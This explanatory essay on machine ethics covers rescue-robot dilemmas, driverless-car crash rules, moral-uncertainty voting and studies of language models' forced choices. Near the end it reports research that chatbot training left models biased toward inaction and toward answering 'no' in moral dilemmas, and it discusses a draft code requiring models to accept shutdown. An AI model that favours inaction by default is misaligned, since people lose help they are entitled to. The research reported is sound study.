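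| First experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third experiment | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

When the picture showed a humanoid robot, people's blame followed much the same pattern as for the human, although the story was identical. The difference between robot and human also disappeared in the first experiment when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner". The second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the effect. Participants blamed both humans and robots more for acting than for refraining. In each study, up to a third of participants refused to treat a machine as something they could blame.

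Later studies are just as mixed. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that both American and Japanese participants put relatively more blame on robots that failed to intervene. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, found that people blamed an AI more than a human in the switch case whether or not it acted, and that in the footbridge case blame depended only on the action. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine. Designers can safely conclude only that people's judgments of robots depend a great deal on how researchers describe and draw the robots.

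Another weakness of all the mine experiments is that the agent has to act to save more people, so a participant who blames an idle robot may want it to count lives or may simply dislike inaction. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) removed this problem by using a drowning case. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three fall into the water, and a lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. Participants judged a robot lifeguard more harshly for saving the two drunks than for saving the innocent man, but did not judge a human lifeguard that way. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, they preferred the robot to save two. So participants held the robot more strictly than a human to whichever standard stood out in the story, rather than simply wanting it to save the most people.

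A robot's choice is partly its programmers' choice. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested the effect of reminding people of this. They gave the mine story to 1,002 adults in the United States and asked each about one of four agents.

| Agent | May divert the train | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
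| Engineers deciding how to program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no significant difference between the repairman and the robot. But support for diverting the train fell from 78.7% to 65.3% when the story mentioned the engineers. Some of the other gaps are only on the edge of statistical significance, but this drop is unlikely to be chance. Chen and Xie suggest that people may be stricter with programmers because programmers have time to think, whereas the repairman has to decide under pressure. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the people who judged the engineers thought the engineers should program the robot to kill one miner and save four.

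## Writing a rule for a machine that will face many cases

An engineer who programs a repair robot decides what it will do before any train has run away, and every robot the company sells runs the same program. The engineer is choosing a policy, a rule that will settle many forced choices among people nobody can yet identify, while the rescuer on the pier makes one choice between two people in front of her.

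Small losses add up under a policy. Tossing a coin between swimmers with a 45% and a 44% chance of survival hardly matters in a single rescue, but over 10,000 rescues it leads to about 50 more deaths. A harmless habit can also become unfair when many machines share it. Nobody would blame a bystander for breaking a tie by helping the swimmer on the left, but if every lifeguard robot along a coast does so, and the cheap campsites are all on the right, campers will drown more often than hotel guests. People can also change their behavior once they know a rule. The philosopher Patrick Lin discusses a driverless car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. If cars did this, riders would have a reason to stop wearing helmets.

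The designer doesn't know who will need rescuing when she writes the rule, whatever the machine can see when the time comes. The argument for saving the greater number is strongest under this kind of ignorance, and even Taurek had no objection to such a policy if people agreed on it in advance. But she may well know that people in remote villages will more often be in the smaller group, and that wheelchair users will more often be hard to reach, so a rule that improves the average person's prospects can still worsen theirs.

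### The moral proxy problem

If a machine bears no responsibility of its own, it acts on somebody's behalf. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls such a machine a moral proxy and asks whose proxy it should be. It could represent its user or the person who used to make the decision, such as a driver. It could instead represent the people who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators. Thoma argues that the answer affects how the machine should treat risk.

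In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. At Accident 1, the team would certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral centre considers only the average number of people saved, so it chooses Accident 2, where the average is 1.5. Thoma thinks that many people with time to reflect would choose Accident 1, to be sure of saving somebody, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

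Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves three people for each success, or 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. The probability of that is about 0.04%, the same as getting at most 33 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Thoma puts it at less than 0.5%, which is correct but understates her case.

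| Number of cases | Saved by always choosing Accident 1 | Average saved by always choosing Accident 2 | Chance that Accident 2 turns out worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

A cautious person can reasonably prefer Accident 1 in the first row, but it is hard to prefer in the last. Thoma writes in a shorter essay for the London School of Economics that we can't design machines both to match good human judgment in single cases and to get the best results overall.

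The risk falls more slowly when the gamble's average advantage is smaller. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three is only 34%, so that Accident 2 saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 cases, the gamble then has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe choice. It would take roughly 14,000 cases to bring that down to 5%, and a rescue centre might never handle that many. A designer who appeals to the long run should check that the machine will face enough cases.

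Whether the outcomes are independent matters even more. Suppose the 50% reflects doubt about whether a new rescue technique works at all. Then 100 attempts will save either 300 people or none, and repeating the gamble doesn't make it safer. Machines that share software are especially likely to fail together, so their designers have less reason than Thoma's example suggests to treat many risky choices as safe when taken together.

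Thoma gives reasons for each answer. Users often have to watch what their machines do and live with the memory, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for gambles they would never have taken. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason to let each user choose a setting. On the other side, designers do make the large choice, even if they don't think of it that way. Whether a particular user's machine ever faces a forced choice is also mostly luck, so it is odd to hold that user responsible.

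The people awaiting rescue also have a stake in the policy. Suppose one person is at Accident 1 and three are at Accident 2, and each thinks they are equally likely to be in any of the four positions. If the centre always goes to Accident 1, each has a 25% chance of rescue. If it always goes to Accident 2, each has a 37.5% chance. Nobody can be partly rescued, so even a risk-averse person has no reason to prefer the lower chance. This favours the risk-neutral policy even in a single case, as long as nobody knows who is where. The user's own caution seems a poor reason to lower these people's chances.

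None of this makes the policy fair to someone who is known to be at Accident 1 and gets no chance of rescue. In an earlier talk, Thoma set that worry aside by assuming the machine could not choose at random. If it could, it might go to Accident 1 one time in three, which would give all four people a one-in-three chance of rescue. Over 100 cases, that would save about 133 people on average instead of 150.

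### An owner's loyalties

If a machine stands in for its user, perhaps it should act on the user's attachments. A man may save his wife before a stranger, so it might seem that his robot may save her first too.

A carmaker has already proposed a version of this idea in public. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts that Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, told an interviewer at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's driverless cars would put their occupants first. "Save the one in the car," he said. After an outcry, he said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided. He may have expected customers to approve, since surveys had found that people want their own car to protect them but want other people's cars to minimise total harm.

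Those two wishes are hard to satisfy together. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, asks whether every car should have the same "ethics settings" or whether owners should choose. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a compulsory setting, because each owner might choose a selfish one even though all would be better off if everyone chose a more altruistic one. If a car in a crash can save either its one occupant or two people outside, and everyone is equally likely to be any of the three, each person has a two-in-three chance of dying under the selfish setting and a one-in-three chance under the altruistic one.

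The marriage case supports a car that favors its owner less than it seems to. The husband on deck chooses whom to help, and he harms neither person. Nobody thinks he may drive over a stranger to get his wife to hospital sooner, and a car that swerves into a pedestrian to protect its owner is much closer to doing that.

It is easier to defend a household robot that rescues its owner's daughter from a lake before a stranger's child, because the robot only gives aid and the family paid for it. But parents may favour their own child because they love her, and the robot does not love her. Its partiality would have to be justified by the parents' being allowed to use what they own for the people they love. That seems reasonable when a private robot must choose between the daughter and one other child. It is less reasonable if the robot would leave five children to drown, and unreasonable for a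 lifeguard robot that a town has bought for everyone. If most rescues came to depend on private machines, favouring the daughter over even one other child would start to look doubtful, because children whose families could not afford a robot would always come last.

### Do trolley cases help with driverless cars?

By 2015, journalists and engineers were describing driverless cars as the trolley problem come to life. A year later, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids published a sceptical reply, which Nyholm summarises in his 2023 chapter. They pointed to differences between the two:

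- Trolley cases stipulate what will happen. A car has only estimates of what might.
- Philosophers tell their students to ignore legal responsibility. After a real crash, nobody can.
- The trolley literature is mostly about why killing differs from letting die, and says little about risk or responsibility in traffic.

In 2018, Johannes Himmelreich doubted that such cases would arise, because a car going too fast to avoid a crash is probably also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about whom to hit. He would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, which he thinks need a political solution because people disagree about them so much. Rebecca Davnall added that when somebody steps out within a working car's braking distance, the safest response is always to brake hard in a straight line.

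In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including the argument that they won't happen. He compares these cases to the ideal gas law in physics. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but the law helps physicists see how pressure and temperature are related. Similarly, an unrealistic crash can help us see which features of a real one matter morally.

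Keeling has the stronger argument here, because ordinary driving also distributes risk among people. In one of Thoma's everyday examples, a car is approaching a person who is stumbling beside the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of hitting and killing the person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming up behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that other car. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 people in total is about 0.7%, and the chance that staying in lane kills fewer than 250 is about 0.1%.

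Changing lanes saves more lives on average, but it moves the danger onto two people who were not in the car's way. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid anyone unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if we think that the trolley should be turned. Read strictly, his rule would keep the car in its lane, and about 100 more people would die over the 100,000 encounters. It would also forbid nearly every swerve, since almost any movement in traffic puts somebody at some risk, so a workable version would need a risk threshold. But a designer cannot improve the brakes to settle whether danger may be moved from one person to another, which is the question that both Lawlor's rule and the trolley cases raise.

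Nyholm and Smids are right that the trolley cases leave out much. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm have since stressed that the people in those cases are equally innocent, while in traffic one person's recklessness often causes the danger. It may then be fair for that person to bear more of the risk. Nyholm himself now thinks the comparison is one useful method among several, partly because listing the differences shows what the trolley cases miss.

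### Can a car do harm?

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard finds another difference: no human is steering. Her defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm starts from people's ownership of their bodies. A pedestrian needs protection from being run over whether or not the car has a driver. But an empty car does not own its body in the way a person does, so it has no similar ground for refusing to help.

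Woollard takes up a case of Keeling's in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake and let the motorcycle kill several pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard asks for whom it would be too demanding. If the car is empty, nobody has to risk their life or do anything at the scene, and the programmers have to write some rule for such cases anyway. She leaves aside the separate question of whether the car may kill the motorcyclist, but thinks that if it may, the law could reasonably require it to.

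The case is different when the car has a passenger. Suppose the car could save the crowd by driving into the motorcycle's path, which would endanger her. A human driver could refuse to make that sacrifice, but the car would carry the passenger into danger without her doing anything. Woollard suggests that she therefore needs protection from being harmed by the car, rather than a driver's permission to hold back.

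Brian Talbot and colleagues, whom Woollard discusses, would drop the distinction for machines. They argue that a robot has no beliefs or desires and is more like an earthquake than a person. It cannot violate a constraint, so all we can want from it is the least harmful outcome. But people design robots, and Talbot and colleagues accept that building one to kill a particular person is hardly better than killing her yourself. Woollard also tests their view with a driverless car taking a patient to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The patient will die if the car stops. Woollard thinks it must stop anyway, and calls any ethics of driverless cars that would let it drive on "utterly implausible".

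Woollard's argument leaves open whether the owner, the programmer or the car does the harm when the car drives on. We count a driver who freezes at the wheel as having hit the pedestrian because we are used to treating a car as an extension of its driver. Woollard thinks driverless cars will need new conventions, and that philosophers may have to negotiate these distinctions rather than discover them.

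### The German commission's rules

Germany was the first country to write official rules for such cases. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 of them in 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the list opens with safety for all road users, and that the commission would license automated systems only if they were expected to reduce harm.

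Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and gives age, gender and physical or mental constitution as examples. On numbers, it contains two sentences that seem to pull in opposite directions:

- "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another."
- "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

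The commission's report explains how both could be true. Once a crash is under way and we can tell who would die, nobody may sacrifice one person to save others. But a program written years earlier might lower every road user's risk equally. It would then have been in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later kills, because nobody could have known who that would be. This is the ex ante reasoning from the suitcase cases, and it has the same weakness, since the designer knows from the start that the program will kill someone. The commission admitted that its members did not fully agree on this point.

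Rule 9 also forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not, so a car may not mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passengers. The commission added in rule 8 that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the circumstances for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer.

Lawmakers adopted the part about personal features but did not address the number of people at risk. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to put human life above property and animals. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. They also prohibit the car from ranking the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants,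 which rules out the policy von Hugo described. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead calls for safety principles under which driverless cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it does not mention dilemmas.

None of these laws tells a manufacturer whether to steer towards one person rather than five.

### Checking a plan against a principle

A manufacturer that has chosen a principle still has to turn it into software. A program can check each available action against the principle before the robot takes it. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel built a program that does this for several principles and installed it in a talking robot called IMMANUEL (*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*).

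The engineer first describes the situation as a small network of causes and effects. For the bystander at the switch, throwing the switch causes one death and not throwing it causes five. Each outcome gets a value: −1 if the one person dies and +1 if he lives, −5 if the five die and +5 if they live. The engineer also lists what the agent intends, which here is to prevent the five deaths. The program then tests each action against the chosen principle:

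- *Utilitarian:* no other action has a higher total. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and leaving it alone scores 1 − 5 = −4.
- *Pareto:* no other action is better in some respect and worse in none.
- *Double effect:* the action is not bad in itself, the agent intends some good and no harm, the harm is not a means to the good, and the good outweighs the harm.

Lindner and colleagues compared the switch with two other cases. In one, a boat carrying four people will sink unless the crew throw the heaviest person overboard. In the other, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will end up in a junkyard unless he exercises, and the lie makes him healthier.

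| Action | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Leave the switch alone | Forbidden | Permitted | Does not apply |
| Throw the man overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Keep him on the boat | Forbidden | Forbidden | Does not apply |
| Tell the lie | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do not lie | Forbidden | Permitted | Does not apply |

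Double effect forbids the lie because the man's false belief is the means of getting him to exercise. More surprisingly, double effect permits throwing a man into the sea, because the program counts an action as the cause of a death only if the person would otherwise have lived, and this man would have died when the boat sank. By the same definition, the driver in Woollard's case of the second jeep would not kill the trapped man.

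The Pareto test forbids leaving the lifebuoy on the pier and permits throwing it to either of the two drowning strangers, which is the verdict most people accept. But it would also permit either throw if there were five swimmers on one side, because each throw saves somebody the other does not. In both cases it permits two actions, so the robot still needs a way to choose between them to avoid dithering like Winfield's.

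The verdicts also depend heavily on how the engineer draws the network. If her network for the footbridge shows that the heavy man's body stops the trolley, then hitting him is a means of saving the five, and double effect forbids the push. If she writes only that pushing kills one and not pushing kills five, the network is the same as the one for the switch, and the program permits the push. The software applies a principle reliably, but a person still has to notice what makes the case difficult. Lindner and colleagues list having to build these models by hand as a limitation.

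Later work extended the method. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) uses it to explain why a plan with several steps fails a principle, for instance because one step is a lie. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines three tests for whole plans. The deontological test rejects any plan that contains an inherently bad action, the utilitarian test rejects any plan that doesn't end in one of the best states the robot could reach, and the do-no-harm test rejects any plan that causes a bad outcome. A robot that stands still on the pier passes the deontological and do-no-harm tests, since it does nothing bad and does not cause anyone to drown, so only the utilitarian test would require it to go for the lifebuoy.

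*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes another system, Juno, that can apply double effect. Juno also needs a list of the intended consequences of each action. A person's intentions are facts about their mind, but in Juno they are entries in a table, and a careless engineer could make a forbidden action permissible by leaving one out.

### Letting moral theories vote

The engineer may not know which principle is right. Lindner and colleagues' program represents uncertainty about which outcomes are good, but the principle it applies stays fixed. In their example, a robot starts with no information about whether people value cakes or deaths. After it observes people praising a cake and condemning a death, it calculates an 80% probability that the utilitarian principle permits baking rather than killing.

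Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, treated the choice of moral theory as uncertain too. They gave each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and trained simple agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley cases. The theories' scores have no common unit, which causes a problem for the obvious way of combining them, which is to multiply each theory's score for an action by its credence and add up the results. If a programmer measures one theory's scores in thousandths, its numbers become a thousand times larger, and it can outweigh the others even when its credence is low.

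One approach is to have the moral theories vote on what the program should do. In *Nash voting*, each theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the program multiplies those votes by its credence in the theory. In *variance voting*, the program rescales each theory's scores by how much they typically vary, so that a theory doesn't get more influence just because its numbers are bigger.

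In one case, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it onto a track with two people, or do nothing and let it hit five. The utilitarian theory counts every death, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad.

| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |
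| Total | −5 | −3 | −5 |

These two sets of scores vary by the same amount, so if each theory has a 50% credence we can add them. Switching wins, although it is neither theory's first choice. If the agent only ever faces this case, switching wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Under Nash voting it almost never wins, because each theory puts its whole budget on its favourite option. The agent then pushes if utilitarianism has slightly more than half the credence and does nothing if it has slightly less.

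Nash voting can also ignore how much is at stake, because a theory that can influence only one decision gains nothing by saving votes. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent two trolley problems in a row with the same budget, the theories spent fewer votes when few lives were at risk. So here too, an agent may need to behave differently when it faces a series of choices rather than a single one.

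Variance voting has a different fault, which is that adding an option no theory favors can change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that would harm a large number of people to the ordinary switch case. Neither theory favored pressing it, but its presence made the agent less willing to throw the switch. Pressing the button scored −300 under utilitarianism, and beside a number that large the difference between one death and five almost disappears after rescaling. If we treat the dilemma as a single choice with five people on the main track, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of just over 50% to throw the switch without the button and about 89% with it. A designer could delete options that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman say that it isn't clear how to do this in more complicated cases. This is a serious defect for a rescue robot because it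 always has terrible options that it would never choose.

Some of these problems may be unavoidable. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no deterministic voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter always gets their way. Later researchers have mostly changed what goes into the vote. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that credences should shift with the circumstances. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the moral judgments of several language models and pulls outlying models towards the consensus. It concedes that there is no agreed way to judge whether one consensus is better than another. Pooling would also do little good if the models had learned the same mistakes from similar text.

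### Rules that restrict only the machine

Companies that build general-purpose AI agents mostly use ordinary prose to describe how the agents should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to build a biological weapon. According to the document, these limit what Claude itself does and "aren't broader goals Claude should promote". Claude must never assist an attack, but the constraint does not require it to do whatever would prevent one.

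This is how philosophers usually understand constraints, and it has a practical advantage. A machine with only prohibitions can always obey all of them by declining to act, whereas one with two absolute duties to prevent disasters could be unable to fulfil both, like Marcus's doctor with two patients. The constitution makes this point about refusal, and adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects.

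Outside the hard constraints, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh costs and benefits, but also to "take special responsibility for not itself causing harm". The constitution distinguishes this from stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to deal with, and says Claude's role should limit such intervention. One reason for such limits is that an agent may have misunderstood the situation. Another is that every copy of a model has the same weights, so "consistent mistakes compound", as the constitution puts it, and a model may wrongly intervene in thousands of conversations on the same day.

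The constitution also uses policy reasoning when it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask "what response policy would be best overall". If a million people ask the same question and one of them means harm, Claude cannot tell which, but it can ask whether answering all of them would do more good than harm. It should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million means harm.

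Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026, restricts the company's models in a similar way. According to THE Journal, a technology magazine, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Rules that only prohibit actions suit an office assistant, because doing nothing is usually harmless. If it declines to send an email, somebody else can send it. But if a lifeguard robot on the pier does nothing, two people drown, and a robot with only prohibitions could stand beside the lifebuoy without breaking any of them. Anthropic's constitution does give Claude one small duty of rescue, which is to always point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. A robot that can throw a lifebuoy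 needs a larger duty, and its designer has to specify where that duty ends.

### One possible rule

The following rule combines a duty to rescue with a constraint on harming. It is meant for a public rescue robot that belongs to nobody in danger. The robot works through the steps in order:

1. If it can save everyone in danger without harming anyone, it does so, unless the attempt would lower the expected number saved.
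2. It rules out any rescue that would seriously harm someone who was not already in danger. If it will harm somebody whatever it does, like a car with failed brakes, it harms as few people as possible.
3. If one of the remaining options would save clearly more people on average, allowing for errors in its estimates, it takes that option.
4. Otherwise it draws at random among the options that would save the most people, treating near ties as equal. It then finishes the rescue it has begun, unless it learns something that makes another option clearly better and it can switch without taking help away from someone who already has it.

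On the pier, the robot reaches step 4 and saves one of the two swimmers. If there are five swimmers on the right, it goes right at step 3. It does not push the heavy man off the footbridge, and it sends the rescue team to Accident 2.

Few people would reject step 1 outright. But Lang and Lawlor, who value giving everybody a chance, might drop the "unless" clause and accept a slightly lower average if the attempt gave both swimmers some hope.

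Step 2 is much more controversial. Kowalczyk would remove it because it prevents the robot from improving everyone's chances in the suitcase case. Many people who believe in constraints would also find it too strict, because it stops a robot from throwing the switch. Kamm and most of the philosophers in the 2009 survey would let a bystander do that. Thomson's later view and German criminal law support the step as it stands. A designer who sides with Kamm would need an exception for redirecting an existing threat from more people to fewer, worded so that it does not also cover the footbridge case.

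Taurek would reject step 3 and toss a coin between one person and five, at least when the robot knows who is where. Timmermann would hold his lottery. In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding defends a "proportional risk" solution for cars, arguing that the trolley problem assumes without proof that killing one to spare more is right. Germany's disability council would object to ranking patients by their chances of survival. By contrast, Berndt's rule would require removing the word "clearly", since even a small advantage saves lives over thousands of cases. The main reason to keep that margin, despite the lives lost, is as a precaution against biased estimates.

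Step 4 ignores everything about the people except whether the robot can save them. Harris would make an exception for a baby and a woman of 90, and most people would make one for a swimmer who has just tried to drown the other. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the robot would need to be very sure of its facts, and a designer who allows them has to decide how sure. Henning would say the draw is unnecessary because a fixed alternating list would also be fair. Tenenbaum would object to the last part of the step, because it would make the robot abandon a child it was wading towards in order to save two others.

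## What language models choose in forced-choice cases

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Nobody writes them a rule for whom to rescue, so there is none to look up, as there would be for a rescue robot. A developer may train a model on general principles, but whom it favours in a particular case depends on all of its training, so researchers find out by asking it. They usually change one feature of a case at a time, as philosophers do, and repeat each question many times.

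### Two patients and one kidney

The study that comes closest to the choice on the pier is *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), led from Penn State University. The researchers asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They took the questions from earlier studies of human participants, which let them compare the models' answers with people's. In the first set, the patients differed in age (18, 32, 55 or 90), in how much they drank before their diagnosis (up to two drinks a day) and in how many dependent relatives they had (up to two). Each model went through the 14 pairs of patients 60 times.

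When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They disagreed about dependants. Given two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with one dependant and the other with two, GPT-4o always chose the patient with two dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the other patient in 92% of its answers. But when the researchers described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice changed in 5 of the 14 pairs, and in all five the patients had different numbers of dependants. So its apparent preference was probably in part a response to the order of the descriptions.

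The models' answers varied much less than people's. About 17% of the human answers went to the less popular patient in a pair. Llama 3.3 70B departed from its usual choice in only 2 of its 840 answers, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most variable model, did so in only 6%. The comparison is a little uneven, because the human figure measures disagreement between people, while the model figures measure variation in one model's repeated answers. A person who answered the same question 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult a single model repeatedly, so the spread of that model's answers is what matters. This is a fair point about a policy, because a kind of patient whom only 17% of people would choose still has some chance with a human decision-maker but may have none with a model.

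In a second set of questions, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 people who had compared all eight combinations generally put age first, but made exceptions when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Suppose a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and has had skin cancer needs the same kidney as a healthy 70-year-old who has one drink a month. The DeepSeek models would give it to the 30-year-old, and the other two would give it to the 70-year-old.

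Models do fixate on one trait, but which one can depend on how the experiment is run. Dickerson and colleagues normally kept all the questions in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. When they started a new conversation for each question, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put age first instead of drinking. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro now had no consistent priority between the two. Faced with a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, they chose whichever one was labeled patient A.

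A third set mixed easy cases with cases that earlier research had found controversial. When one patient was better placed in every respect, the models made the same choices as people. In the controversial cases, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had been waiting. They also often did not treat having children as making up for a patient's record of serious crimes, whereas people did.

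Finally, Dickerson and colleagues went back to the first 14 pairs and added the option of tossing a coin. People chose it fairly evenly across the pairs. The models rarely chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, did so far less often than people did. Offering a different way to avoid choosing, such as "I need more information", made little difference to most models.

The experiment doesn't show that the models would ignore the case for a lottery on the pier, because every pair of patients differed in some way, even if only by one drink a day. The question was closer to Hare's, about whether half an hour at sea should settle who lives. The models nearly always chose on the basis of the small difference, while people often tossed a coin. Hosseini suggested to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, that people toss coins because "they don't want to accept agency". If so,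 some people did so out of discomfort with choosing, rather than because they believed the patients' claims were equal.

Training can make a model choose a coin toss more often. The researchers took four smaller models, none of which had ever chosen the coin, and trained them further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Afterwards the models tossed often, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had tossed. Any program may struggle to match people's decisions here, since the best of the four models predicted 66% of them and a simple decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 64%.

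### Answering no twice

In the kidney cases, neither patient gets the organ by default. Other researchers test whether models are biased against intervening by describing the same two outcomes twice, with the default reversed. One description is not enough, because a model that refuses to intervene could disfavour either the act or its result.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit a deer. The deer is lying by the road, badly injured and in pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

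| | The friend is waiting for the driver's word | The friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Will you stop your friend? |
| Yes | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| No | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end will answer yes and then no, while someone who wants the deer left alive will answer no and then yes. Answering no both times leads to opposite outcomes, and the researchers count this as omission bias, a preference for not intervening that persists when the default is reversed. Answering yes both times is an action bias.

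Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder used paired descriptions in four studies published in 2025, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, they gave 13 moral dilemmas, such as ones about assisted suicide and whistleblowing, to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models favoured inaction more than people did. Unlike people, they also leaned towards answering "no", even when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant what "yes" had meant. Both biases appeared again in the second study, which used reworded dilemmas, and in the third, which used everyday quarrels from Reddit.

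The fourth study investigated the cause of these biases. Llama 3.1 showed neither bias before its developers trained it to be a chatbot, and showed both strongly afterwards. A version trained on data from psychology experiments showed neither. So this model's biases came from the chatbot training, which was meant to make it behave well, perhaps because people who rate chatbots' answers reward caution. The comparison covered only one family of models, so we don't know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

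Thirteen dilemmas are too few to compare models reliably. Lee and colleagues built a larger test, OMIT, from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an existing collection. They used one language model to rewrite the dilemmas in pairs and another to answer them as a follower of each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's. They kept the 218 pairs in which at least two theories firmly supported opposite outcomes, and gave these to eight other models without assigning the models a theory.

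| Model | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

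The number after a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but it answered yes to both versions of more than a fifth of the dilemmas. Its choice of outcome therefore depended on the default in 29% of cases, close to Gemma 3 27B's 34%.

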